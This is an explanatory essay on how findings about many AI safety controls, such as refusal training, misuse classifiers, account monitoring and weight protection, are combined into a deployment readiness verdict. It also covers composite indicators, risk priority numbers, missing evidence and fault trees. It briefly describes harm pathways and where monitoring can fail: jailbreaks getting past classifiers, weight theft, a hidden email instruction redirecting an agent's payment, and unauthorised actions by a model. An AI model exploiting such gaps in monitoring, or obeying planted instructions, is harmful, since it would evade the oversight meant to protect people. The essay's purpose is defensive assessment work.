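# Combining Many Safety Controls into a Single Readiness Judgment

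## What a readiness judgment combines

A readiness judgment is a decision about whether an AI system may go into use. Whoever makes it must combine findings about many separate safeguards into one verdict: ready, not ready, or ready on conditions. Two older fields are relevant to this task. Statisticians have worked for decades on condensing many measurements into a single figure, and safety engineers have studied how protective measures back each other up and how they fail together.

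### One release and five of its controls

On September 3, 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a hosted language model. Hosted means that it runs on servers under the company's control. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface and never receive its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need in order to run a copy. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Much of the case for release therefore rested on controls, meaning measures to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers these five, among others:

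- Refusal training. The model learns to turn down requests that company policy forbids, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals.
- A misuse classifier. A fast program checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model sorts the answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high.
- Account monitoring. Accounts that pass a risk threshold may go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and the company can restrict or ban them.
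- Protection of the weights. Access controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and dedicated detection tools guard against theft.
- Incident response. A rapid-response team investigates newly discovered jailbreaks and fixes the weaknesses behind them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that developers stack controls because each technique has limitations, and calls this practice defence-in-depth.

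The controls have to interrupt harm pathways. A harm pathway is one sequence of events by which a deployment could lead to a given harm. In one pathway, a criminal disguises a request for attack code, the model complies, the classifier misses the answer, and the criminal breaks into a power company before anyone reviews the account. In another, a thief copies the weights and runs the model on private hardware, where the company's classifier and account reviews no longer apply. OpenAI grouped Astra's cyber risks into two broad categories: misuse by malicious people and unauthorised harmful actions by the model itself.

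Decision-makers rely on indicators, which are recorded measurements or ratings that stand for the state of a control, because nobody observes that state directly. Indicators for similar things can disagree. Without help from the other safeguards, Astra refused 98.2% of OpenAI's own set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological risks. SecureBio, an outside tester, tried a different set of requests on a version with safeguards and found that 82.9% were refused. For account enforcement and the security of the weights, the public card describes the controls but gives no success rates.

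Some risk, called residual risk, always remains once the controls are in place. OpenAI acknowledges, for instance, that its monitor for unauthorised model behaviour may miss cases or step in after the harm has happened. A verdict of "ready" accepts this residual risk. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the release, OpenAI gave its verdict in one sentence, which said it believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In practice the verdict was conditional, since OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

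### The rule behind a committee's verdict

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership assesses whether a model is ready to deploy. The group considers the model's capabilities and the risks that go with them, the safeguards and how well they work, and the baseline risk from other developers' models. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. Leadership then decides, and the policy contains no formula for the assessment, the recommendation or the decision.

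An aggregation rule is the formula or procedure that turns several scores into one score or verdict. The committee has one even if nobody has written it down. Its rule is determined by which of the possible combinations of findings it would accept and which it would reject.

A single decision reveals very little of that line. If the committee accepted Astra, it ought to accept a similar system that does at least as well on every control. But an outsider can't predict from the Astra decision whether the committee would accept a system with better refusals and weaker protection of the weights, because the decision doesn't show how much of one the committee would trade for the other.

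A committee that judges each case can consider context that no score captures. This is an advantage because a formula works badly in situations its designer didn't foresee. But the committee still has to combine that context with its other inputs. If the same findings would lead to different verdicts in different months, its rule for combining them is unstable, which is hard to notice while the rule is unwritten.

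Leaving out a total score does not remove the need to combine results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes a scorecard for AI models that is a grid of kinds of safety against ways of deploying the model. The scorecard has no overall index because a single composite score is "not a defensible basis" for deciding on a release. That is a good reason to publish the whole grid, but anyone who uses it to decide whether to release the model must still reduce many cells to one decision.

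### Four forms of verdict

In published schemes the verdict usually takes one of four forms, or some mixture of them.

A checklist records whether a system meets each requirement. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) suggests one with five items: goals aligned with the commander's intent, confidence from rigorous testing, oversight, sound data and prepared operators. Full readiness requires a satisfactory score on all five. Under this proposal, an urgently needed system may still be deployed with one item only partly met. But a low score on an item such as alignment may rule out deployment, so someone has to decide which gaps are tolerable.

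A tier is a named level. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores countries from 0 to 100 on their preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI and groups the scores into five tiers. Countries with 60 and 79 points are both "Moderately Prepared", while a country with 80 is "Well Prepared". Other tiers trigger requirements. In OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" or "Critical" level of capability needs stronger safeguards.

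Numerical scores preserve finer differences. The ProofAgent Index, from *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), rates AI agents from 0 to 100 by combining four dimensions, including behaviour in tests and compliance with applicable controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses percentages to grade AI companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks. Someone must set a pass mark before a score can be used to authorise anything.

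A gate is a condition that the system has to meet whatever its other scores are. A system can fail a gate and still get a high score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short program that runs seven checks on a system that has learned by trial and error, such as whether it violates its limits at most 1% of the time and needs intervention at most 10% of the time. The program returns a "hard pass", which is true only if all seven checks succeed, and a "soft score", which is the share that succeed. A system that violates its limits half the time but passes every other check fails the hard pass, with a soft score of 6/7, or about 0.86.

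### Two systems, two rules

The same divergence appears with graded scores. Two invented systems each have five controls, scored from 0 (the control does nothing) to 1 (it works fully).

| | Scores on the five controls | Average | Pass mark: average of 0.75 | Floor: at least 0.6 on every control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.76 | admitted | rejected |
| System B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | rejected | admitted |

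The pass mark admits System A, although one of its controls barely works. The floor reverses both verdicts. The systems are unchanged between the two columns, and neither rule looks unreasonable as written.

The rules differ in compensability, which is how far a high score on one control can make up for a low score on another. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* advises index builders to consider whether to allow it. A plain average allows it without limit. System A's weak control could fall to 0.15 and the average would still be 0.75. If the other four controls had perfect scores, the fifth could be missing and the average would be 0.8. *The Sentience Readiness Index* reports that its own average may overstate readiness, because research is the strongest category in every country and professional preparedness the weakest.

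Under the floor, high scores on other controls cannot make up for a score below 0.6. This also produces awkward results, since the floor rejects a system that scores 1.0 on four controls and 0.59 on the fifth but admits one that scores 0.6 on all five. Other formulas fall between these two formulas. Whether System A is in fact more dangerous depends on which control scored 0.2 and whether any of the other four would stop the same harm, which the table does not show.

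### Where composite indicators come from

The average in the table is a composite indicator, one number calculated from several indicators. Development agencies and economists made such numbers prominent because they wanted a rival to national income as a measure of how well people live. Stanton (2007) recounts the early attempts in *The Human Development Index*. A United Nations research institute published a "level of living index" for 20 countries in 1966. In 1979 M. D. Morris of the Overseas Development Council averaged infant mortality, life expectancy and literacy into a Physical Quality of Life Index. The United Nations Development Programme introduced the Human Development Index in 1990, giving equal weight to health, education and income. The economist Amartya Sen, a principal consultant on the project, at first saw no point in such a crude figure. Mahbub ul Haq, the project's leader,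 answered that they needed a measure of "the same level of vulgarity as GNP – just one number", but one that took more account of people's lives.

Many others followed, and by 2006 one review listed more than 160 composite indicators. Their builders used widely differing methods. At a workshop in 2003, held by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, participants asked for international guidelines. The two bodies issued a working paper in 2005 and revised it into the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which sets out ten steps:

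1. Theoretical framework: define what the number should measure.
2. Data selection: choose the indicators and check their quality.
3. Imputation of missing data: estimate the values that nobody recorded.
4. Multivariate analysis: study how the indicators vary together.
5. Normalisation: put them on a common scale.
6. Weighting and aggregation: decide how much each counts and how to combine them.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: test how far the result depends on the earlier choices.
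8. Back to the data: take the number apart again to see what drives it.
9. Links to other indicators: compare it with related measures.
10. Visualisation of the results: present it clearly and accurately.

Most of these steps have a counterpart in judging safety controls. The early steps may deserve the most effort. The European Commission advises that defining the concept and choosing the indicators can take up to two thirds of the total time.

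### Ranking and absolute judgment

The handbook is mainly about comparing and ranking countries. A ranking only has to get the order right, so it stays the same if every country's score is ten points too high. A deployment decision usually concerns whether one system's controls are good enough, so a score ten points too high can lead to the release of a system that would otherwise have been rejected.

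Some standard methods for combining indicators score systems only relative to each other. For each indicator, min-max normalisation, one of the methods in the handbook, subtracts the group's lowest value from each system's score and divides by the range, so the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1. If Systems A and B are the whole group, A gets 1 and B gets 0 on each of the first four controls, and the reverse on the fifth. The averages become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, where they had been 0.76 and 0.70. If every control in both systems worked half as well, all ten original scores would halve, but the normalised averages would still be 0.8 and 0.2. The method discards how well the controls work in absolute terms, which is the information a deployment decision needs.

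The consequences of a hidden weakness also differ. The OECD treats composite indicators as a way to start a discussion, and it cautions that they may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" when their construction is not transparent. A country whose index hides a poor school system can discover the problem later from the underlying data, but an attacker who finds the one weak control in System A can exploit it while the average score is still high.

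Much of the evidence about AI systems is comparative. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak test, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but whether 91.5% is enough depends on how many times an attacker can try and what the other controls catch.

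## Listing the controls and scoring the evidence for each

A formula can't correct for a control that is missing from the list. Both rules in the example of Systems A and B start from scores for five controls that somebody had to choose. If System A's weak control had been left off the list, System A would have averaged 0.9 and also passed the floor.

### From harm pathways to a list

One way to build the list is to write down the steps in each harm pathway and note which control should interrupt each step. For example, a thief might obtain an employee's password, reach the server that holds a model's weights, copy them and run the model elsewhere. Access controls should keep the thief off the server, and limits on outgoing traffic should stop the copying. The company can do very little once the thief has a copy, and the list should record that gap. The misuse classifier does not belong on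 this pathway, even if it scores well.

People think of some pathways more readily than others, so a grid helps to find the missing ones. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, files and payment systems. The grid has five entry points for trouble: a malicious user, outside content such as web pages, a compromised tool, contaminated memory, and the agent's own misjudgment with no attacker involved. Each is paired with seven kinds of damage, including data leaks, lost files and unauthorised payments, for a total of 35 combinations.

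Li and colleagues use the grid to design test tasks, but a team can also fill its cells with controls. In one cell, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the agent reads it while doing a harmless task and sends money to the wrong account. A filter on incoming text might catch the instruction. Requiring a person to confirm every payment might stop the transfer, and would also help against unauthorised payments from the other four entry points. An empty cell means that nobody has named a control for that combination. The gap may not matter much, since the researchers don't claim that every combination is equally common or feasible. The grid is most useful for cases that a list compiled from reports of attacks would miss, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files because it guessed which ones its user meant.

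In medicine, some teams also score each control against each failure. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) did this for proton therapy, a radiation treatment for cancer, in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*. They listed 44 ways a treatment could go wrong across 20 steps, and experts rated how much three checking methods would reduce the risk from each. Checks based on the machine's log files cut the total risk score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7%, and an independent recalculation of the dose by 8.5%. The detailed ratings show that the recalculation is essential against errors in the images, models and calculations behind the dose, though someone who saw only the totals might drop it. The report recommends combining the methods.

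The OECD handbook says the choice of indicators should ideally rest on "what is desirable to measure and not on which indicators are available". Starting from existing documents and test results is quicker, but refusal tests are fairly easy to run and produce neat percentages, so a list made this way may contain four of them and nothing about theft. The results in OpenAI's public card for Astra would produce a similar list. Four refusal tests are also indicators of a single control, so listing them as four controls counts refusals four times.

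Some assessments have good reason to count only what is documented. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* presents an index of how far the people affected by AI can influence its development. The index credits only practices that leave public, dated evidence. It excludes anything behind a login or a confidentiality agreement, because the people affected could not inspect it. This rule suits an index meant to reward openness, but it would work badly for a decision about the security of a model's weights. A company has good reason to keep the most informative evidence for that decision confidential, such as a report on an attempted break-in. An internal committee can read that report and should score it.

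### Promised, in place, working

An indicator can support three claims about a control: that the company has promised it, that it is in place, and that it works. The evidence for each claim is different, as these invented examples show.

| Control | Promised | In place | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | The company's policy requires one for biology and chemistry | Server records show that it screens all traffic | It blocked 90% of harmful answers in an outside test |
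| Protection of the weights | The policy limits who may copy them | Access records list twelve people with permission | Hired intruders spent a month trying to copy them and failed |
| Incident response | The policy sets a deadline for fixing new jailbreaks | A full team is on duty | The team fixed a planted jailbreak within the deadline |

None of these claims guarantees the next. Companies have broken published commitments, and a classifier can screen every conversation and still miss most attacks. A control can also work without the company having promised to keep it, in which case the company could switch it off without breaking its word. For a release decision, evidence that the control works matters most, and a promise is mainly evidence about whether the company will keep it in place.

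Indicators that support one claim are often used as evidence for another. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on pledges they had made to the US government. It judged whether a company empowers its trust and safety team by looking for a named team and for documents indicating that the team had adequate resources or authority. Those documents support the claim that the team is in place, but they don't show whether it has ever stopped a harmful release. The OECD handbook describes the same problem in indexes of innovation, which may add research spending to the number of new products. An index meant to measure performance should count only the products.

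A single scale can also blur the claims. On Mushkani's three-point scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, a company earns 0.5 for declaring its product accessible to disabled users, with a stated scope and date, and 1 if the claim is independently verified. The scale sensibly rewards better evidence, but the same 0.5 could come from a good control that nobody has checked or a mediocre one that was checked thoroughly. Three separate entries avoid this confusion by recording whether the control is promised (yes or no), whether it is in place (yes or no), and how well it works (a measured rate or "not tested").

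### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

Promises are the easiest of the three to compare from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares those of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after pledging to at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The researchers work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored only the frameworks, not system cards, research papers or internal practice, because a framework is a continuing commitment while a system card describes one moment, and because companies that publish more would otherwise have an advantage.

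They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: finding known and unknown risks and modelling how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: setting the largest acceptable risk and measurable thresholds that correspond to it.
- Risk treatment: choosing safeguards, checking that they work and monitoring them.
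- Risk governance: deciding who is responsible, who audits the decisions and what the public learns.

Each criterion has a checklist. Under the risk tolerance criterion, a framework should state how much risk the company will accept in each domain, for example as a number of deaths or a described scenario. Vague wording such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. A company can earn the score for some criteria in either of two ways, such as evaluating its models rigorously itself or having outsiders do it.

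Every criterion receives one of seven scores:

- 0%: the framework does not mention it.
- 10%: it barely acknowledges the subject.
- 25%: it addresses part of it, with sparse details.
- 50%: it has a structured approach with important gaps.
- 75%: it gives substantial detail, with minor gaps.
- 90%: it is comprehensive and covers unusual cases.
- 100%: it meets the highest possible standard.

One researcher initially scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores to check that the reasoning was sound and the companies were treated equally. The team repeated this until few disagreements remained. It published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggested improvements, along with the passages it relied on, so readers can check the basis for any score they dispute.

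| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
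| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% | 51% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that adopts, for every criterion, the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks. It would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where good provisions exist but few companies have them. For instance, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis the imaginary company reaches only 28%, so companies have few good provisions to copy.

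Two details affect how to read the table. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. Anthropic's score applies to the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues state that their percentages assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. A company could score well for defining thresholds of dangerous capability even if it set them too high to catch anything, or for promising outside audits even if it hired auditors who lacked the expertise. A company with strong controls and sparse paperwork would score badly. The percentages are easy to misread as measures of safety, partly because the description of the 75% level includes "implementation appears thorough", although the scorers read only policies and could not observe any implementation.

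The choice of evidence also changes how companies rank. SaferAI scored Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that draws on broader evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, and SaferAI scores such commitments. A committee deciding on a release could therefore use a SaferAI score only to fill the "promised" column.

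### Ratings that only give an order

SaferAI's seven levels have a clear order, but it is less clear that the distances between them mean anything. Averaging the levels requires assuming that the step from 0 to 25% is worth as much as the step from 50% to 75%.

Suppose two companies receive these ratings on three criteria of equal weight:

| | Ratings | Average | Same levels numbered 0 to 6 | Average |
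|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 25, 25, 10 | 20 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| Company Y | 75, 0, 0 | 25 | 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 |

Company Y ranks higher with SaferAI's numbers. Numbering the seven levels from 0 to 6 instead puts Company X ahead, even though the frameworks and the order of the levels stay the same.

The OECD handbook explains this with a standard classification of measurement scales. An ordinal scale, such as a restaurant rating, gives only an order, so any relabelling that preserves the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts. The only permitted relabelling has the form

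f(x) = ax + b, with a > 0.

If each score x is relabelled as ax + b, with a positive, the average changes by the same formula, so whoever had the higher average keeps it. Converting SaferAI's percentages to a 0–6 scale does not follow this formula, because it turns steps of 10, 15, 25, 25, 15 and 10 percentage points into equal steps of 1.

Interval scales don't support ratios, because their zero is arbitrary. In one of the handbook's examples, an index divides each country's temperature by that of the hottest country and averages this ratio with a humidity score. One country's index rises slightly from one year to another if the temperatures are in Celsius, but falls slightly if they are in Fahrenheit. Ratios require a ratio scale, such as weight, where zero means none of the quantity.

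Stelling and colleagues put extra levels near the ends of their scale because distinguishing absence from minimal presence takes more precision than distinguishing cases in the middle. That is a reason to include a 10% level, but it doesn't establish that a 75% rating is worth three 25% ratings, as averaging assumes. A scorer may decide that it is, but this is a value judgment and needs its own defence.

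Some comparisons hold however the levels are numbered. A system that rates at least as high as another on every control stays ahead. When each system has three ratings, the one with the higher middle rating (here, Company X) also stays ahead. The number of controls that reach a given level does not change either.

Measured rates avoid much of the problem. A classifier that blocks 90% of attacks blocks twice as many as one that blocks 45%. But equal increases in the rate may not be equally valuable. Raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the attacks that get through by a factor of ten, from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100, while raising it from 50% to 59% cuts them by less than a fifth, from 50 to 41. Anyone who scores a control from 0 to 1 should write down what the number measures.

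### Why carmakers dropped the risk priority number

Multiplying ratings asks even more of a scale than averaging them. Engineers did it for decades in failure mode and effects analysis, a method of listing the ways in which a product or process can fail and deciding which to fix first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the idea to 1949 and says that Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. A team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often its cause arises) and for detection, where 10 means that checks are very unlikely to catch it. The product is the risk priority number:

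RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest numbers.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that multiplication is not defined on ordinal scales. The severity scale is especially doubtful because it ranks four kinds of effect, from annoyances to safety failures, on one scale. Multiplying ordinal ratings also means that renumbering the levels can reverse priorities. A failure rated 10, 2 and 2 has an RPN of 40 and takes priority over one rated 4, 3 and 3, which has an RPN of 36. If the ten levels ran from 0 to 9 instead, the products would be 9 and 12, and the second failure would take priority.

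The car industry's own complaint about the RPN was more practical. In its 2008 manual, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2008), a trade body, suggested that the RPN should not be the main measure of risk and advised against setting thresholds on it. In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a method called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). Gray (2019), an AIAG director, gives the reasons in the slides *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*: the RPN weights its three factors equally, and one value can stand for very different combinations of ratings. In Gray's example, 21 combinations produce an RPN of 80, including severity 10 with detection 1 and severity 1 with detection 10.

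Barsalou gives a starker example, comparing two failures. The first, with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2, threatens someone's life, but checks usually catch it. The second, with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10, is almost unnoticeable to customers, and nothing catches it. Multiplying the three scores gives both failures a risk priority number (RPN) of 120. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, so engineers were already using a gate on severity to make up for the formula.

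Action Priority uses a table that labels each of the 1,000 combinations high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. The life-threatening failure gets "high" and the unnoticeable one gets "low". A "high" requires an improvement or a written justification for not making one. In Barsalou's simulation of 10,000 combinations, acting on every "high" and "medium" would require about as many improvements as acting on every RPN of 100 or more, so switching from that cut-off to Action Priority mainly changes which failures get attention.

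The RPN is still in use. A 2021 standard from the engineering society SAE allows either method, and Emert and colleagues used the RPN in their study of proton therapy. They accept the objections but defend a narrower use. If the same people apply the same scales to a process with and without a check, the change in the total can indicate how much the check helps, as long as nobody treats the total as a probability or relies on a single failure's rank. This is a reasonable defence for comparing checks, though a figure such as 40.3% still depends on how the levels are numbered. It does not help with a release decision, which depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Emert and colleagues also say that fixed RPN thresholds are not generally defensible.

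An AI company that multiplied the same three factors would have the same problem. A common nuisance that nobody monitors could get the same score as a lethal attack that monitoring usually catches.

### When evidence is missing

Suppose System A's developer reports the four scores of 0.9 and says nothing about the fifth control. The committee doesn't know that the fifth control's true score is 0.2, so its verdict depends on how it treats the missing score.

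| Treatment of the missing score | Average | Pass mark: average of 0.75 | Floor: at least 0.6 on every control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None missing (0.2 reported) | 0.76 | admitted | rejected |
| Leave the item out | 0.90 | admitted | admitted |
| Impute System B's score of 0.7 | 0.86 | admitted | admitted |
| Score it zero | 0.72 | rejected | rejected |
| Block the verdict | none | no verdict | no verdict |

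Leaving the item out has the same effect as never having listed it. It also rewards the developer for withholding a bad result, which raises the average by 0.14.

Imputation means filling the gap with an estimate. The simplest version in the OECD handbook uses the average score of the systems that reported one, which here is System B's 0.7. A more elaborate version predicts the missing value from the other indicators. If those indicators tend to rise and fall together, four scores of 0.9 would probably lead to a high prediction. The handbook quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called imputation "both seductive and dangerous" because it can lull people into believing the data are complete.

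Multiple imputation keeps some of the uncertainty. The analyst draws many possible values for the missing score and calculates the result for each. If every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, System A passes the average in 85% of draws, since it needs 0.15 on the fifth control, and passes the floor in 40%. These figures are more informative than a single filled-in value, but they depend entirely on the assumed range of scores.

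Most imputation methods also assume that the value itself has nothing to do with why it is missing. The handbook's counterexample is income, which rich households are less likely to report. No statistical test can detect this pattern. Safety controls give an obvious reason to suspect it, since a developer may stay silent because the result was bad. It may also stay silent because the details would help attackers, or because nobody ran the test. The record should include whichever of these explanations the developer gave.

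Scoring missing evidence as zero removes the incentive to leave evidence out. SaferAI's scale, for example, gives a framework 0% for any criterion it does not mention. The drawback is that a control with no evidence gets the same score as one that was tested and found useless. Scoring this way also makes System A fail on its average, although it would have passed on its true scores.

Mushkani's index reports three scores, which count missing items as zero, leave them out, or count them as one. It also reports coverage, the share of items for which there is evidence. System A would get 0.72, 0.90 and 0.92, with coverage of 80%. The spread was much wider in the index's first results. OpenAI led with a score of 0.32 based only on the available evidence, which covered about 40% of the items. If coverage were the same in all parts of the index, counting the missing items as zero would give about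 0.13, and counting them as one would give about 0.73. For safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends using the lowest of the three scores and requiring a minimum level of coverage.

The committee can also use the highest and lowest possible scores to decide whether to delay the verdict. System A's average is between 0.72 and 0.92, a range that includes the pass mark, so the missing score could determine whether the system passes and the committee should wait for it. If the other four controls had scored 0.95, the average would be at least 0.76 whatever the fifth score was, and a committee using only the average could go ahead, though one using the floor would still have to wait.

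### When raters disagree

Two people can read the same evidence and give different scores. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, raters agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. They disagreed mainly because the commitments were ambiguously worded and companies had published different amounts of detail. All the authors then discussed each disputed score until they agreed.

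Agreement rates need careful interpretation because raters sometimes agree by chance. If two raters ignore the evidence and each randomly answer "no" to 70% of yes-or-no items, they will still agree on 58% of the items.

The direction of disagreement between raters can matter more than the amount. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) compared three experts who rated AI responses for safety and quality. One expert scored higher than another in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, with ties in the rest. Random differences would have made the two shares about equal. The stricter expert consistently saw the responses as more harmful and less useful as therapy. An average of the two experts' scores would reflect neither one's standard, and replacing one of them with a new rater could shift every result.

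The same study found that ratings of severity and likelihood of harm were highly correlated (0.914). Raters who can't separate the two will count one impression twice when they multiply the ratings. Multiplication also enlarges disagreements. If one assessor's three ratings are each double another's, the RPN is eight times as high. Emert and colleagues cite a study in which RPNs from experienced assessors varied by a factor of ten.

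Some of this is avoidable. Clearer definitions help when the wording is the problem, and Emert and colleagues recommend anonymous scoring with a moderator, which should make it harder for a senior colleague's opinion to decide the score. SaferAI's reviewers checked scores that a colleague had already given, which is good for catching errors but may bias the reviewers towards the first score. Mushkani has two people score a sample of the index's items, reports how well they agree and publishes a log of how disputes were settled.

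Each rater should score alone before any discussion, and the record should keep the first scores, the reasons for them, and the result that would change the score the raters settle on. Suppose System A's weak control is the protection of its weights. One rater gives it 0.2 because hired intruders copied a test file within a day. Another gives it 0.6 because the company has since closed the hole the intruders used. The raters settle on 0.2 until somebody repeats the test. System A's average is high enough to pass with either score (0.76 or 0.84), but it meets the floor only with 0.6.

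## Working out how the controls depend on one another

Even when the raters agree that System A's weak control scores 0.2, the danger depends on whether another control would stop the same harm. Someone has to work out, for each harm pathway, which controls back each other up and which rely on each other.

### Redundant, jointly necessary and enabling controls

Redundant controls are controls any one of which is enough to stop the harm. Take a criminal who sends a disguised request for attack code. The model may refuse. If it complies, the misuse classifier may block the answer, and if the classifier misses it, account monitoring may lead to a ban before the criminal has all the code. Suppose that each of these three controls misses 10% of such attempts. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so that a miss by one control makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. With miss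 rates q₁, q₂ and q₃, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

q₁ × q₂ × q₃ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Jointly necessary controls must all work for harm to be prevented. If a company keeps copies of a model's weights at three data centres, a thief needs only one copy, so the protection has to hold at every site. If it fails 10% of the time at each site, independently, a thief who tries all three succeeds with probability

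1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃) = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%.

The individual miss rates are the same as before, but the combined rate is 271 times as high. An average of the three scores would be the same in both cases, which is one reason the rule for combining scores has to fit the structure.

An enabling control prevents nothing itself, but another control depends on it. Account monitoring, for instance, reads logs. A monitor that catches 90% of the attempts it can read will catch only

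0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%,

if logs exist for only 80% of traffic. Its miss rate rises from 10% to 28%. Even this assumes that criminals' traffic is as likely to be logged as anyone else's. If the missing 20% all comes from one product and the criminals happen to use that product, the monitor catches none of them.

The scores for logs and the monitor combine in the same way as those for two jointly necessary controls, since both have to work. Enabling controls such as logs are still worth marking separately, because even perfect logs provide no protection if nobody reads them, and because several controls often rely on the same logs.

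We can classify a control by imagining that it fails while everything else is in order. If the harm is still prevented, the control is redundant on that pathway. If the harm follows, the control is jointly necessary with others. If another control stops working as well, the failed one is an enabling control. The classification can differ between pathways. For example, the misuse classifier is one of three redundant controls against the criminal's request, but it has no role once a thief has the weights.

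### Drawing one pathway as a fault tree

Engineers draw these relationships as a fault tree. The event they want to prevent goes at the top, and the failures that could cause it go below, joined by logical connections called gates, which are unrelated to the gates in a deployment decision. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens, while the event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events below does.

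Lunt uses a fire protection system as an example in teaching slides from the University of Nottingham. The system fails to respond to a fire if the detectors fail or the water fails. Detection fails only if the heat detector and the smoke detector both fail, so those two are redundant. The water fails if the pump doesn't start or the nozzles are blocked, so the system needs both a working pump and clear nozzles.

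The criminal's request for attack code gives this tree:

- Top event: the criminal obtains working attack code. This takes all three of the following failures (AND gate).
  - The model complies with the disguised request.
  - The misuse classifier misses the answer.
  - Account monitoring does not stop the criminal in time. Either of two failures is enough (OR gate).
    - The logs do not contain the conversation.
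    - The logs contain it, but the monitor misses the attempt.

If logs cover 80% of traffic, the combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.28%, nearly three times the rate with complete logs.

Analysts then look for what *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* calls minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. The criminal's tree has two, each with three failures. The fire system has three: the pump alone, the nozzles alone, or both detectors together. A cut set with only one failure shows where a system has no backup, which is useful to know even if nobody can estimate the probability of any branch.

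Fault tree analysis spread through the nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set it out for the US nuclear regulator. NASA adopted it later. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986 because an early calculation had given an unacceptably low probability of mission success. Until then it relied on qualitative methods such as failure mode and effects analysis, which generally considers failures one at a time and so is weaker at identifying combinations of failures.

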